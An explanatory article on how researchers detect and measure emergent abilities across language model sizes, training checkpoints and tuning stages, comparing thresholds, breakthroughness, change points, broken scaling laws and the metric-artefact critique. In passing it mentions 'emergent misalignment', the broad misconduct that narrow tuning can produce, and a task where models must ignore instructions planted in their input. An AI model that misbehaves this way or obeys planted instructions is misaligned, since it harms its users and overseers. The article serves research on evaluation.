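# Measuring emergence in language model families with behavioural probes

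## What does emergence mean for a language model, and what is a behavioural probe?

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text. Developers usually train the same design at several sizes, so researchers can give every size the same test and see which ones pass. OpenAI did this in 2020 with eight sizes of GPT-3, using sums such as "What is 556 plus 497?". It gave each model 2,000 random problems, with fifty solved examples at the start of every prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the sizes, as reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020).

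| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0 | 0.15 |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9 | 0.75 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9 | 0.90 |
| 13 billion | 55.5 | 8.4 |
| 175 billion | 100 | 80.4 |

On three-digit sums, the four smaller models nearly always fail, while the largest is right four times in five. OpenAI also checked whether memorisation could explain this result. Only 17 of the 2,000 problems appeared in the training text, and the wrong answers often looked like a forgotten carry, which memorisation would not explain.

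However, OpenAI trained no models between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, a thirteenfold step, so we can't tell from these results whether the ability appears abruptly or improves steadily between those sizes. When the sums have one digit fewer, the 13-billion-parameter model already gets half of them right.

### Scale and the stages of training

A model's parameters are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Its training tokens are the words or parts of words it learns from. Its training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes. People use "scale" for all three, which is harmless only when they rise together.

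Parameters, training tokens and compute rise together in OLMo 2, a model family (models from one developer with a shared design and training recipe). *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) lists its 1-billion-parameter member at 4 trillion tokens and 3.0 × 10²² training operations, and its 32-billion-parameter member at 6 trillion tokens and 1.3 × 10²⁴. The three measures no longer give the same ranking when Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, is included. It has 0.6 billion parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, and the paper lists it with more compute than the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, so either could be called the larger model. Despite its extra compute, Qwen3-0.6B averages only 57% on seven standard tests, compared with 75% for that OLMo model.

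Training also happens in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token over a vast amount of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. During training, developers save copies of the network, called checkpoints. Most developers then tune the base model further. Instruction tuning uses tasks phrased as instructions and paired with good responses. Preference tuning pushes the model towards answers that human raters, or a model used in their place, rate more highly. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model attempts problems with answers a program can verify, mostly in mathematics and code, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Models trained this way tend to write out long working before they answer, and people call them reasoning models. Developers usually follow this order, but it can vary, and some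 models skip a stage.

### The definition of 2022

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They added that performance stays near random up to some threshold of scale, then rises well above it. Their examples included transliteration, unscrambling words, a 57-subject knowledge test and GPT-3's arithmetic. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still opens its account of emergence with this definition, but notes that others dispute whether the rise is sudden.

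An explainer by CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, notes that this one-line definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, though the paper plainly relies on both. That makes three claims: that a model meets the definition, that the change is sudden, and that it is unpredictable. One can be true without the others.

The claim that small models lack an ability goes further than the evidence, which is that certain small models scored near chance with a certain prompt. Other small models may do better. Wei and colleagues report 14 tasks on which Google's 137-billion-parameter LaMDA and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 both scored near chance, while PaLM, a later Google model, beat chance with 62 billion parameters. They say that the scale at which an ability appears is not a fixed property of the ability. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) gives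 a clearer example, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model that gets 99% on a set of simple additions.

The model size at which an ability emerges also depends on the score required to count it as present. Wei and colleagues put the onset of three-digit arithmetic in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters, the size that scores 8.4% in the table above. Requiring half the answers to be right would move the onset to 175 billion.

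Suddenness describes how sharply an ability goes from absent to present. CSET notes that professional basketball players have abilities they lacked at age five, but developed them gradually. Language models can improve gradually too. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, tested seven sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on every multiplication up to 99 × 99. Scores rose steadily from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters: 55.0, 75.9, 79.3, 93.2, 97.1, 98.6 and 98.6%. However, the smallest model already gets more than half right, so these results can't show how the ability began. Where a jump does appear, researchers have long disputed whether all-or-nothing scoring produced it.

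If an ability is absent in small models, its appearance in larger ones is supposed to be unpredictable. The six smallest GPT-3 models all score below 1% on three-digit addition, so a line drawn through their scores wrongly predicts failure at 175 billion parameters. This only shows that extrapolating the same score over model size fails. A finer measurement of the same small models might give a better forecast.

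People do get these forecasts wrong. Given one worked example, GPT-3 stayed at chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google then scaled PaLM, a model of the same general type, to 540 billion parameters, and it beat chance. Forecasts that don't involve a scaling curve can also be wrong. CSET describes a competition in which researchers predicted in 2021 how well language models would do on certain tasks by 2022, and their predictions were far too low.

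### The older meaning

Physicists and biologists used the word "emergence" long before it was applied to language models. In *Emergence*, a physicist's survey of the idea across the sciences, McKenzie (2025) defines it as novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack. A piece of gold is shiny, for example, but a single gold atom is not. Discontinuity and unpredictability often accompany this novelty, but according to McKenzie nobody has established that either is necessary or sufficient for emergence.

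In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) say a system shows emergence when a simpler description of the whole becomes possible and still predicts what the system will do. Novelty alone is not enough, and the change need not be sudden. For example, we can describe a fluid by the position and momentum of each molecule, or by bulk quantities such as mass and pressure. For most purposes, once we know the bulk quantities, facts about individual molecules add almost nothing to the forecast.

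Krakauer and colleagues give several reasons why a jump in a test score proves very little by this standard. Water freezes as one quantity, temperature, changes, whereas the "scale" on the horizontal axis of a scaling curve (a score plotted against scale) combines billions of interdependent parameters and an enormous body of text. Training also adjusts every part of the network towards its target, so a new ability may be closer to engineering than to the spontaneous order of a crystal. Their best example is a computer program that does nothing useful until somebody writes its final control loop. Its performance then leaps, but nobody would call that emergence.

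Krakauer and colleagues would be persuaded by evidence from inside the network that it had reorganised around a compact set of internal variables. They discuss one candidate, OthelloGPT, a small model trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello. It appeared to form an internal representation of the board, and scaling played no part in this. They are still cautious about calling it emergence, because a later study found something more like a large collection of rules of thumb, and the evidence that the model uses its board representation to choose moves was weak.

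Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, also objects that definitions based on performance leave out what happens inside the network, but he concludes that neural networks show genuine emergence. He argues from general features of these systems, such as their nonlinearity and extreme sensitivity to starting weights. He may be right, but his argument applies equally to every trained network, so it can't help determine which abilities, such as addition or spelling, emerged in a given model family.

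The objection from complexity science is right that a jump in a score does not show internal reorganisation. But the behaviour has still changed, whether or not we call the change emergence, and that matters to someone who needs to know if the next model can break into a server. A more modest and usable notion is the emergence signature, a stated, computable pattern in behavioural scores that researchers take as a sign that a behaviour has appeared.

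### Sizes, training steps and tuning stages

A behaviour can appear along different axes, and the word "appear" doesn't mean the same thing on each.

When researchers compare model sizes, each point on the curve is a separate network. OpenAI trained the 13-billion-parameter and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 separately, so the larger model's ability to add did not develop in the smaller one. When researchers compare training steps, they test checkpoints from a single run, so the behaviour appears in a network that lacked it before. The number of parameters stays constant during the run, while tokens and compute grow.

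Across tuning stages, researchers compare a base model with versions tuned from it. A gain here is the hardest to read. The tuning may have taught something new, or it may only have made the model show an ability that it already had, which researchers call elicitation. Size comes into it as well. Wei and colleagues describe an experiment in which instruction tuning made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse and helped only at roughly ten times that size. Another group soon got a similar effect at 11 billion with a different architecture, and OpenAI used human feedback to make a 1.3-billion-parameter model that human raters preferred to much larger ones. The threshold belonged to the recipe. ("Emergent misalignment", the broad misconduct that can follow narrow tuning, is a different use of the word and carries no claim about size.)

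### Behavioural probes and linear probes

A behavioural probe is a test that uses only a model's outputs, or the probabilities it gives to possible outputs, under fixed conditions. A probe can measure a skill, as OpenAI's addition test does, or a tendency, such as how often a model answering a set of questions agrees with a user who is wrong. To compare models, researchers give all of them the same set of probes, called a probe battery, in the same way.

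The scoring rule is part of a behavioural probe, as are the other fixed conditions. *AI-rithmetic* (2026), a study of addition in recent commercial models, removes the commas from each response, selects the string of digits closest to the true sum and requires an exact match. A response that contains several numbers therefore passes if any one of them is right. Even under this lenient rule, most of the models make a noticeable share of errors when adding 20-digit numbers.

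A model's score can depend heavily on the test conditions. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 gets 97.8% of multiplications right to 15 significant digits with its reasoning setting at maximum, and 14.2% at minimum. Someone who overlooked the setting could mistake these for the scores of two different models and conclude that the ability emerged between them.

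Wording also affects the results. Sato measured the largest number up to which a model makes no multiplication errors. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, this limit ranged from 26 to 43 across five phrasings of the same request. The measure is volatile by design because one error ends the count, but the phrasings differ only trivially.

A behavioural probe can show that a model does something under stated conditions, but not that a model is unable to do it, because another prompt might succeed. It gives at most hints about mechanism, though these can be good. For example, the smallest Qwen2.5 model answers 1 × 1 with 2, while the 32-billion-parameter model makes its first error at 34 × 29, answering 1006 instead of 986, which looks like a carrying mistake. Sato also found that the correlation between accuracy and word statistics from a public web corpus falls from 0.27 to 0.04 as the models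 grow. He interprets this as a shift from memory to calculation. That is plausible, but the larger models get nearly everything right, which leaves little variation in accuracy for word statistics to explain.

A linear probe, unlike a behavioural probe, uses a model's activations, the numbers that its internal layers produce as it processes a prompt. The researcher records these activations and trains a simple classifier to predict some property from them, such as whether a sum needs a carry. If the classifier works on new prompts, the activations contain that information in an easily readable form. A linear probe can therefore detect information that a behavioural probe misses, for example when a model represents the carry but still prints the wrong digit.

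But the network may not use what the classifier finds. To find out, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the answer changes. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, include this test in their standard for emergence. Under that standard, a compact internal circuit should track the ability and account for the behaviour without reference to the individual weights, and interfering with the circuit should change the behaviour. They judge that most of the 137 abilities catalogued in 2022 have not been tested against this standard.

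Internal evidence is still useful. The four models in *Modular Arithmetic* score between 98.5 and 100% on addition, so it is hard to distinguish them or learn how they add from their scores alone. Inspecting their internals revealed separate pathways for separate digit positions, even in models that read a number like 147 as a single token.

Linear probes also require access to activations, which developers of closed models don't give to outsiders, and a researcher has to train a new classifier for each network. Behavioural probes work on any model that answers questions, which is why comparisons of different developers' models rely heavily on them.

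### Why researchers measure emergence

The most obvious reason to study emergence is to forecast what models will be able to do. Wei and colleagues note that a model's average error in predicting text falls regularly with scale over more than seven orders of magnitude. Scores on individual tasks change much less regularly. A developer can therefore know fairly well how good the next model will be at predicting text without knowing which tasks it will be able to do.

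Safety testers would see some warning of a dangerous skill, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, in smaller models if it grew gradually, but not if it came in a jump. A jump could therefore leave them unprepared, because good tests take time to build. CSET notes that almost a year passed after the release of GPT-4 before researchers had designed and run trials of whether language models help people plan biological attacks.

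The remaining reason is to understand training itself. A training run can produce hundreds of checkpoints, each with billions of parameters, and that is too many to analyse each one in detail. If a behavioural score changes sharply between two checkpoints, that interval is a sensible place to start.

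## What counts as an emergence signature, and how is it computed?

Researchers need a rule to find such an interval, or the model size at which an ability begins, from a row of scores. Several rules are in use, and they can give different answers for the same scores, as two hypothetical curves show. Each curve shows the fraction of correct answers on a test for five models of one family, ordered from smallest to largest.

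- Jumping curve: 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.60
- Steady curve: 0.02, 0.17, 0.31, 0.46, 0.60

Both curves begin and end at the same score. A useful rule for detecting sudden emergence should tell them apart.

### Absolute and relative thresholds

The simplest rule is an absolute threshold. The researcher picks a pass mark, and the onset is the smallest model or earliest checkpoint whose score exceeds it. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, applied this rule to 91 short tasks, such as turning "run" into "running". They tested about 20 checkpoints per model from the first trillion tokens of training, and their main comparison dates each task to the first checkpoint above 80%. They placed tasks that never passed 80% together at the end of the order, as if the model had learned them at 1,001 billion tokens. This placeholder works for ranking tasks but should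 not be averaged with real onsets.

An onset shows where a score reaches the pass mark, but not how sharply the score rises. With a pass mark of 0.5, both hypothetical curves have their onset at the fifth size. An easy way to distinguish them is to vary the pass mark. As it rises from 0.05 to just under 0.60, the jumping curve's onset stays at the fifth size, while the steady curve's onset moves from the second size to the fifth.

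The pass mark can be a ranking instead of a percentage. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) counts a capability as present once the model rates the correct next token as the most likely, and defines onset as the first training step at which this happens. The rule assumes that the model doesn't later return to a wrong answer, which held in that study but doesn't hold everywhere. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) followed several members of Pythia, a model family released with its checkpoints for research. In the 70-million-parameter model, a score for induction (continuing a pattern from earlier in the text) fell from 0.93 to 0.36 late in training. That score comes from the model's attention layers, not a behavioural probe, but a behavioural onset would miss a similar loss because it records only the first success.

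A relative threshold replaces the fixed pass mark with a share of the model's own best score, say 80%. This can badly mislead when models differ in strength. A model that peaks at 0.10 passes at 0.08, when it still fails 92% of the items, but a model that peaks at 0.95 has to reach 0.76. Liu and colleagues suspect this is why their models agreed much less about the order of learning under relative thresholds. The measured onset can also change later if further training raises the best score. Relative thresholds make more sense for questions about a single model, such as when it had finished most of its learning on a task.

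### Linearity and breakthroughness

BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests that Srivastava and colleagues released in 2022, came with two measures that summarise a whole scaling curve. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) gives the formulas. The calculation involves sorting the scores by model scale, taking the change from each score to the next, and finding the signed range, which is the highest score minus the lowest, made negative if the highest score belongs to a smaller model than the lowest does.

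Linearity = signed range ÷ √(mean of the squared steps)

Breakthroughness = signed range ÷ √(median of the squared steps)

One enormous step raises the mean a great deal and barely affects the median, so a jump lowers linearity and raises breakthroughness.

The jumping curve has steps of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.55, and a range of 0.58. The squared steps are 0, 0.0001, 0.0004 and 0.3025. Their mean is about 0.076, whose square root is 0.275, so linearity is 0.58 ÷ 0.275, or about 2.1. Their median is 0.00025, halfway between the two middle values. Its square root is 0.0158, so breakthroughness is 0.58 ÷ 0.0158, or about 37. The steady curve has steps of 0.15, 0.14, 0.15 and 0.14. The mean and median of their squares are equal, so both measures are about 4.0.

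Berti and colleagues list figure-of-speech detection and identifying chemical elements among the BIG-bench tasks with high breakthroughness. For GPT-3, at the five sizes given earlier, breakthroughness is about 15 on three-digit addition and about 3 on two-digit addition. The same models give very different values when the sums are one digit shorter, so breakthroughness is a property of a particular probe in a particular model family rather than of addition in general.

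Breakthroughness is also fragile, because it divides by a median step close to zero. Raising the second score of the jumping curve by 0.02 and lowering the third by 0.01, which is ordinary noise on a small test, reduces breakthroughness from 37 to 23. If the median step is exactly zero, breakthroughness is undefined.

Both measures are also unaffected by the height of the curve. If every score were divided by ten, so that the largest model got only 6% right, neither value would change.

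### Families with few sizes

Suppose the developer had released only the first, third and fifth models. Three scores give two steps, and the median of two numbers equals their mean, so the two measures always give the same value.

| Scores | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.60 | 2.1 | 37 |
| 0.02, 0.17, 0.31, 0.46, 0.60 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.02, 0.03, 0.60 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
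| 0.02, 0.31, 0.60 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

With three sizes, the steady curve has the higher breakthroughness, the opposite of what the measure is meant to show. For any three rising scores, both measures range from 1.4, when one step accounts for the whole rise, to 2, when the steps are equal. Breakthroughness therefore cannot identify a breakthrough in a family released in three sizes.

A fourth size helps less than one would hope, because breakthroughness then depends on a single middle step. Removing one of the first four scores from the jumping curve gives a breakthroughness of 19, 29 or 58, depending on which score is removed. Linearity has a related problem, since a perfectly straight line scores 2 with three sizes, 4 with five and 7 with eight. Comparing the raw values across families with different numbers of sizes is therefore meaningless.

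Most real families have few sizes. Liu and colleagues, for example, tested OLMo 2 at 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and OLMo 3 only at 7 billion. GPT-3, with eight sizes, and Qwen2.5, with seven in Sato's multiplication test, offer more than most. For a family with three sizes, researchers can defensibly report only an interval, such as "below the threshold at 7 billion parameters and above it at 13 billion". Testing checkpoints adds many more data points, but these show change over training steps rather than model size. Narrowing the interval would require training models of the sizes in between.

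### Change points and broken scaling laws

With dozens of checkpoints, researchers can search for the point in training where the pattern of scores changes. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) does this for a model from Meta's OPT family. It compares how well the model predicts grammatical and ungrammatical sentences at each checkpoint, then uses change-point methods, including CUSUM, to look for shifts in the gap.

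In its basic form, CUSUM subtracts the overall average from every score and keeps a running total of the differences. The most likely change point is where that total is furthest from zero. For the jumping curve, the total reaches −0.456 after the fourth size, which correctly puts the change between the fourth and fifth. But for the steady curve, which has no break, it reaches −0.436 after the third size, almost as far from zero. This happens because the method is designed to detect a shift between two flat levels, and a steady slope is similar enough to produce a large total too. A change point is therefore weak evidence of a jump until the researcher has compared it with a steady trend.

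Change-point methods can also put the onset in different places. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) fits three joined straight lines to a training curve and takes the first joint, where the rise begins, as the emergence point. Other researchers use the steepest point, which usually comes later, and a high pass mark is reached later still. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) also fits an elbow (a bend in the curve), but with pretraining loss (the average error in predicting text) on the horizontal axis.

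A broken scaling law describes the entire curve instead. A power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, join several such lines with smooth bends. With one bend, the formula is:

y = a + b · x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c·f)

Here x is scale and y is the score or error. The constant a is the limit that y approaches, b sets the height of the curve, and c₀ is the slope of the first segment. The curve bends at scale d, where the slope changes by c. A smaller f makes the bend sharper. If the small models are only guessing, c₀ is zero and the curve begins flat. A jump from chance would appear as a flat start followed by a bend at d with a small f.

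Caballero and colleagues compared five formulas, and theirs extrapolated best on 75% of language tasks, against 10% for the runners-up. They point out that with enough segments their formula can fit any smooth curve, so a close fit doesn't show that a break exists. One break already requires six constants, which five scores can't determine, and each additional break adds three. Even if the researcher knows the chance level and fixes the flat start, four constants remain, and scores from before the break give almost no information about where it will occur. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) adds that most methods for fitting scaling laws return a single best estimate with no uncertainty range.

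Some researchers combine detectors to reduce false alarms. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) claim strong emergence only when a broken scaling law, a change-point method and an elbow fit all agree.

### Cliff's delta between neighbouring sizes

Cliff's delta compares the individual results of two models instead of their averages. If one result is drawn at random from each model, delta is the probability that the larger model's result is higher, minus the probability that the smaller model's is. It runs from −1 to 1. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing chatbots' brand recommendations, gives the conventional labels: negligible below 0.147, small up to 0.33, medium up to 0.474, and large from there up. Huang and colleagues compute delta between adjacent models and resample their test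 scenarios to get a range for it.

When every answer is either right or wrong, Cliff's delta equals the difference in accuracy. The jumping curve has deltas of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.55, of which the first three are negligible and the last is large. The deltas on the steady curve alternate between 0.15 and 0.14, just either side of the threshold between small and negligible. The measure therefore distinguishes the two curves. But if the developer releases only the smallest and largest models, both curves give a single delta of 0.58. Having too few model sizes can thus make steady growth look like a jump on Cliff's delta, whereas it makes breakthroughness miss real jumps.

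Delta has another weakness on graded answers, because it counts how often one result beats another but doesn't measure by how much. If every answer from the smaller model scores 6 out of 10 and every answer from the larger one scores 7, delta is 1, its highest possible value, even though the improvement is only one point. Delta therefore needs to be reported alongside the plain difference in scores.

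### Falling and U-shaped curves

Scores can also get worse as models grow, which researchers call inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on a public contest for tasks that show it, in which 11 of the 99 submissions won prizes. In one winning task, the model has to repeat a sentence exactly, including a mistake such as "prios" for "priors". Small models usually copy the mistake. Larger ones correct it more often, possibly because they are better at predicting grammatical text, so they score lower.

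McKenzie and colleagues attribute inverse scaling on other winning tasks to an easier task hidden inside the real one, to misleading examples in the prompt, or to undesirable patterns in the training text. They also had people check the answers, which matters because a true-or-false test with swapped labels would almost certainly show inverse scaling due to the labelling error alone.

The decline may not last. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that performance on six of the eleven tasks improved again in sufficiently large models. With a single worked example in the prompt, the scaling curves for all eleven became U-shaped or flat. Inverted-U curves also occur. On a task where the model must ignore instructions planted in its input, performance improved with scale and then got worse.

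Most of the detectors handle these shapes poorly. Take hypothetical scores of 0.50, 0.35, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60. Their linearity is about 2.3, close to the jumping curve's 2.1, although the two curves have very different shapes. Linearity for the first three scores alone is −2.0. With a pass mark of 0.45, the onset is at the smallest model and the dip isn't recorded. A broken scaling law can fit the dip given enough data, but with only a handful of model sizes it is better to report the sign of each change in score.

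An average can also dip while the successful models are still improving. Zhao and colleagues trained small networks to count, using 250 random seeds at each size (a random seed fixes a run's random choices, such as its starting weights). As the networks became wider, average accuracy on long sequences fell and then rose. Accuracy kept rising among the runs that got at least half the answers right, and the average dipped because there were fewer of these runs.

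### An early test on software tasks

O'Brien, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering*, tried to identify emergence by calculation instead of judging curves by eye. They fitted a straight line to a model family's scores against parameter count and measured the scores' distance from it with both the mean absolute error and the root mean square deviation. Anything above 0.10 would count as emergence. They chose that limit before testing, by generating artificial smooth and emergent curves and looking for a value that roughly separated them.

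O'Brien and colleagues tested four sizes of CodeGen1-multi, an early family of models for writing code, with 0.35, 2.7, 6.1 and 16.1 billion parameters. The tasks were fixing bugs, translating Java to C#, and writing a short description of a code change, with 100 items for each task. They scored exact matches and used measures that give partial credit for resembling the reference answer, such as BLEU, which counts shared runs of words.

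Almost every deviation was far below 0.10. The only two above 0.10, at 0.104 and 0.115, came from one prompt on a reworded version of the bug-fixing test, where the largest model's score dropped. That model started its answers with a comment and spread the code over several lines, but the expected answer was all on one line. O'Brien and colleagues concluded that they had no evidence of emergence, and noted that Wei and colleagues had seen it mainly in much larger models.

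The conclusion is fair, but the test would have missed most jumps. On a parameter axis without a log scale, the largest model is far to the right of the others, so the fitted line tilts towards it. If the four models had scored 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.60, the two deviations would be about 0.06 and 0.07, and the test would classify the jump as linear. If the three smaller models had scored zero, the largest would have to score about 0.68 to exceed the limit on one measure and about 0.83 on the other.

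The problem is worse for code translation. BLEU stayed below 0.2 at every size, so a flat line at 0.1 is always within 0.1 of the scores. The best-fitting line has an even smaller root mean square deviation, so no curve with scores in that range could have counted as emergent. O'Brien and colleagues fixed the limit in advance, which kept them from choosing a convenient one, but it would also have been worth checking that the test could give a positive result with these sizes and realistic scores.

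### What to state before testing

The definition of an emergence signature has to specify which measure of scale it uses and whether that scale is plotted logarithmically. Suppose models with 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters score 0.06, 0.6, 6 and 60%. The score is proportional to size, so the points form a straight line when size is on a linear axis, but on a logarithmic axis they stay near zero and then rise sharply. Breakthroughness, which uses scale only to sort the models, is about 11 on either axis.

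*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) argues that a jump visible on a linear axis of training steps is stronger evidence than one seen only after logarithmic rescaling. But linear axes can distort too. An ability that develops gradually between steps 100 and 1,000 looks like a vertical line on a linear plot of 100,000 steps, so it is safer to show both. For comparisons across several families, McKenzie and colleagues warn that using training compute as the scale can mislead because families differ in how much data they use per parameter.

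The threshold has to be reported with the chance level. Guessing yields 25% on a four-option test, so a model can pass a 20% threshold by guessing. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) describes BIG-bench's correction, which subtracts a low reference score from the raw score and divides the result by the difference between the highest possible score and the reference. The reference can be the chance level, in which case a raw score of 0.25 on the four-option test becomes 0 and a raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.47.

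A model that guesses on four-option questions won't score exactly 25%. It will usually score between 17 and 33% on 100 questions, and between 20 and 30% on 300, the minimum in the inverse scaling contest. Repeated testing makes a lucky pass more likely. A guesser with a 2.5% chance of passing one test has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of 20 independent tests. The real figure is lower because neighbouring checkpoints aren't independent, but requiring two or three passes in a row is still a sensible precaution.

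The number of sizes determines which detectors can be used, so the plan should include it, along with the rule for handling a model that never passes and the results that would count against the claim. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* predicted that a particular internal pattern appears before the ability to copy repeated sequences, and stated in advance that one family in which the ability came first would refute this. It found no such family.

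Finally, an onset should be reported with a range. Resampling the test items shows how much the onset depends on the choice of questions. Measuring how much it depends on the training run requires training the same model several times with different seeds. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* used ten seeds at each Pythia size and found that the same capability appeared at different training steps, and that in some of the smaller models it never appeared. Most developers release one run per size, and an onset measured on that run could have been different with another seed.

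## Does a sudden jump come from the model, the metric or the training run?

Suppose four models in a family score close to zero and the fifth gets most answers right. The fifth may have learned something the others could not. But the scoring rule may also have made steady progress look like a jump, or the fifth training run may have gone well by chance while the fourth went badly. All three explanations can be partly true of the same curve, and researchers have tested each.

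### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argue that most reported jumps are metric artefacts, meaning that they come from the way researchers score the answers and not from a change in the model. They start from the average error in predicting the next token, which falls smoothly as models grow. The probability of getting any one token right therefore rises smoothly too. But exact-match scoring gives credit only when every token of the answer is right. If an answer has L tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, then

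accuracy ≈ p^L

For a five-token answer, the formula gives these values:

| Probability of getting each token right | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

Over the first three rows, the per-token probability rises in steps of 0.2, but whole-answer accuracy gains 14 points and then 42. The average number of wrong tokens falls by one at each step. The jump in accuracy is much sharper for longer answers. A 100-token answer is correct 0.6% of the time at a per-token probability of 0.95, 37% at 0.99, and 90% at 0.999.

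Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not really independent. This affects the formula's predictions because questions differ in difficulty. If a model gets every token right on half the questions, and each token with probability 0.4 on the other half, its average per-token probability is 0.7. For five-token answers, the formula predicts that 17% of whole answers will be right, but the model would get just over half right. The formula is therefore a guide to the curve's shape but not its values, and real curves can be less steep.

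Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, using the four sizes of GPT-3 that OpenAI then offered, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Exact-match accuracy jumped when the answer had four or five digits. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, roughly the number of tokens someone would have to change to correct the answer, and the improvement looked steady. Since the outputs were identical, only the scoring can explain the difference between the two curves.

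However, Berti and colleagues reproduce these plots and deny that the claimed abilities disappear in them. Four points are too few to tell whether they do. The largest model is 26 times the size of the next largest, so a jump anywhere in that gap could look like a steady slope.

Multiple-choice tests have a different threshold. The model gets full credit if it gives the correct option the highest probability, and no credit otherwise. If four models of increasing size give the correct answer to a two-option question probabilities of 0.40, 0.45, 0.49 and 0.51, their grades are 0, 0, 0 and 1. Their Brier scores, which for two options are the squared distance between that probability and 1, fall gradually from 0.36 to 0.30, 0.26 and 0.24 (lower is better). Schaeffer and colleagues found that the jumps Google's LaMDA family showed on some tasks under multiple-choice grading disappeared under the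 Brier score.

But a test's overall score is an average over many questions. If the models pass the halfway mark on different questions at different sizes, the average rises gradually even with all-or-nothing grading. The score jumps only if the models pass that mark on many questions at about the same size, and the grading rule doesn't explain why they would.

Schaeffer and colleagues also looked for jumps across all of BIG-bench and found them under at most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics, as measured by breakthroughness. In a separate, hand-compiled list of emergent abilities, more than 92% appeared under either multiple-choice grading or exact match. This fits their argument, but it would be stronger evidence if they had compared it with the share of all BIG-bench results that use those two metrics, because 92% would be unremarkable if nearly all the results use them.

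The cut-off for breakthroughness is another weakness. Berti and colleagues report that it was 100 and call this stringent. Three-digit addition, one of the best-known examples of emergence, would not have qualified, because its breakthroughness is about 15 on the five GPT-3 sizes given earlier.

In a last experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues trained small image networks, in which nobody had reported sudden abilities, and deliberately made such abilities seem to appear by choosing a sharp metric. This proves that a metric can create a jump, but not that one created the jumps in language models. Schaeffer went further in an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI): "The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric." The paper is more careful and gives two other causes: researchers test too few large models and ask too few questions.

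### Too few questions

A model that gets one question in a thousand right will score zero on a 100-question test about 90% of the time (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905). On a scaling curve, it then looks the same as a model that can't do the task at all, so any later rise seems to start from nothing. The chance of scoring zero falls to 37% with 1,000 questions and 5% with 3,000.

Schaeffer and colleagues generated extra arithmetic problems and found that all four GPT-3 models beat chance on both tasks, even under exact match. This undermines the claim that the smaller models lacked the ability altogether. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

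Adding more questions would help much more at the bottom of the curve than at the top. In OpenAI's test of three-digit addition, the smallest model's score amounts to three correct answers out of 2,000. Someone guessing plausible totals would get about one right, so 2,000 problems are too few to distinguish this model from a guesser. But the rise between the two largest models is far too large for sampling error to explain.

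### What a smoother metric leaves unexplained

The obvious reply to Schaeffer and colleagues is that users need the whole answer to be right. An invoice with one wrong digit in the total is wrong, and a program with one wrong token may not run. If a model family goes from 3% of answers right to 77%, it has become useful for the task, regardless of how its per-token accuracy changed.

Still, the metric argument matters for forecasting. If per-token accuracy improves smoothly, a developer can measure it in small models, extrapolate it, and calculate when larger models will start to get whole answers right. For long answers, though, a small error in the extrapolation can make the developer miss the jump or predict it too early. With 100-token answers, a per-token accuracy of 0.99 means 37% of answers are right, while 0.995 means 61%.

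Partial credit also distorts results. If the correct sum is 4,243 and each digit is a token, edit distance scores 4,244 and 9,243 equally because each has one wrong digit, although the first is off by 1 and the second by 5,000. A smooth curve under edit distance shows that the outputs increasingly resemble the right answers, which isn't quite the same as getting better at addition.

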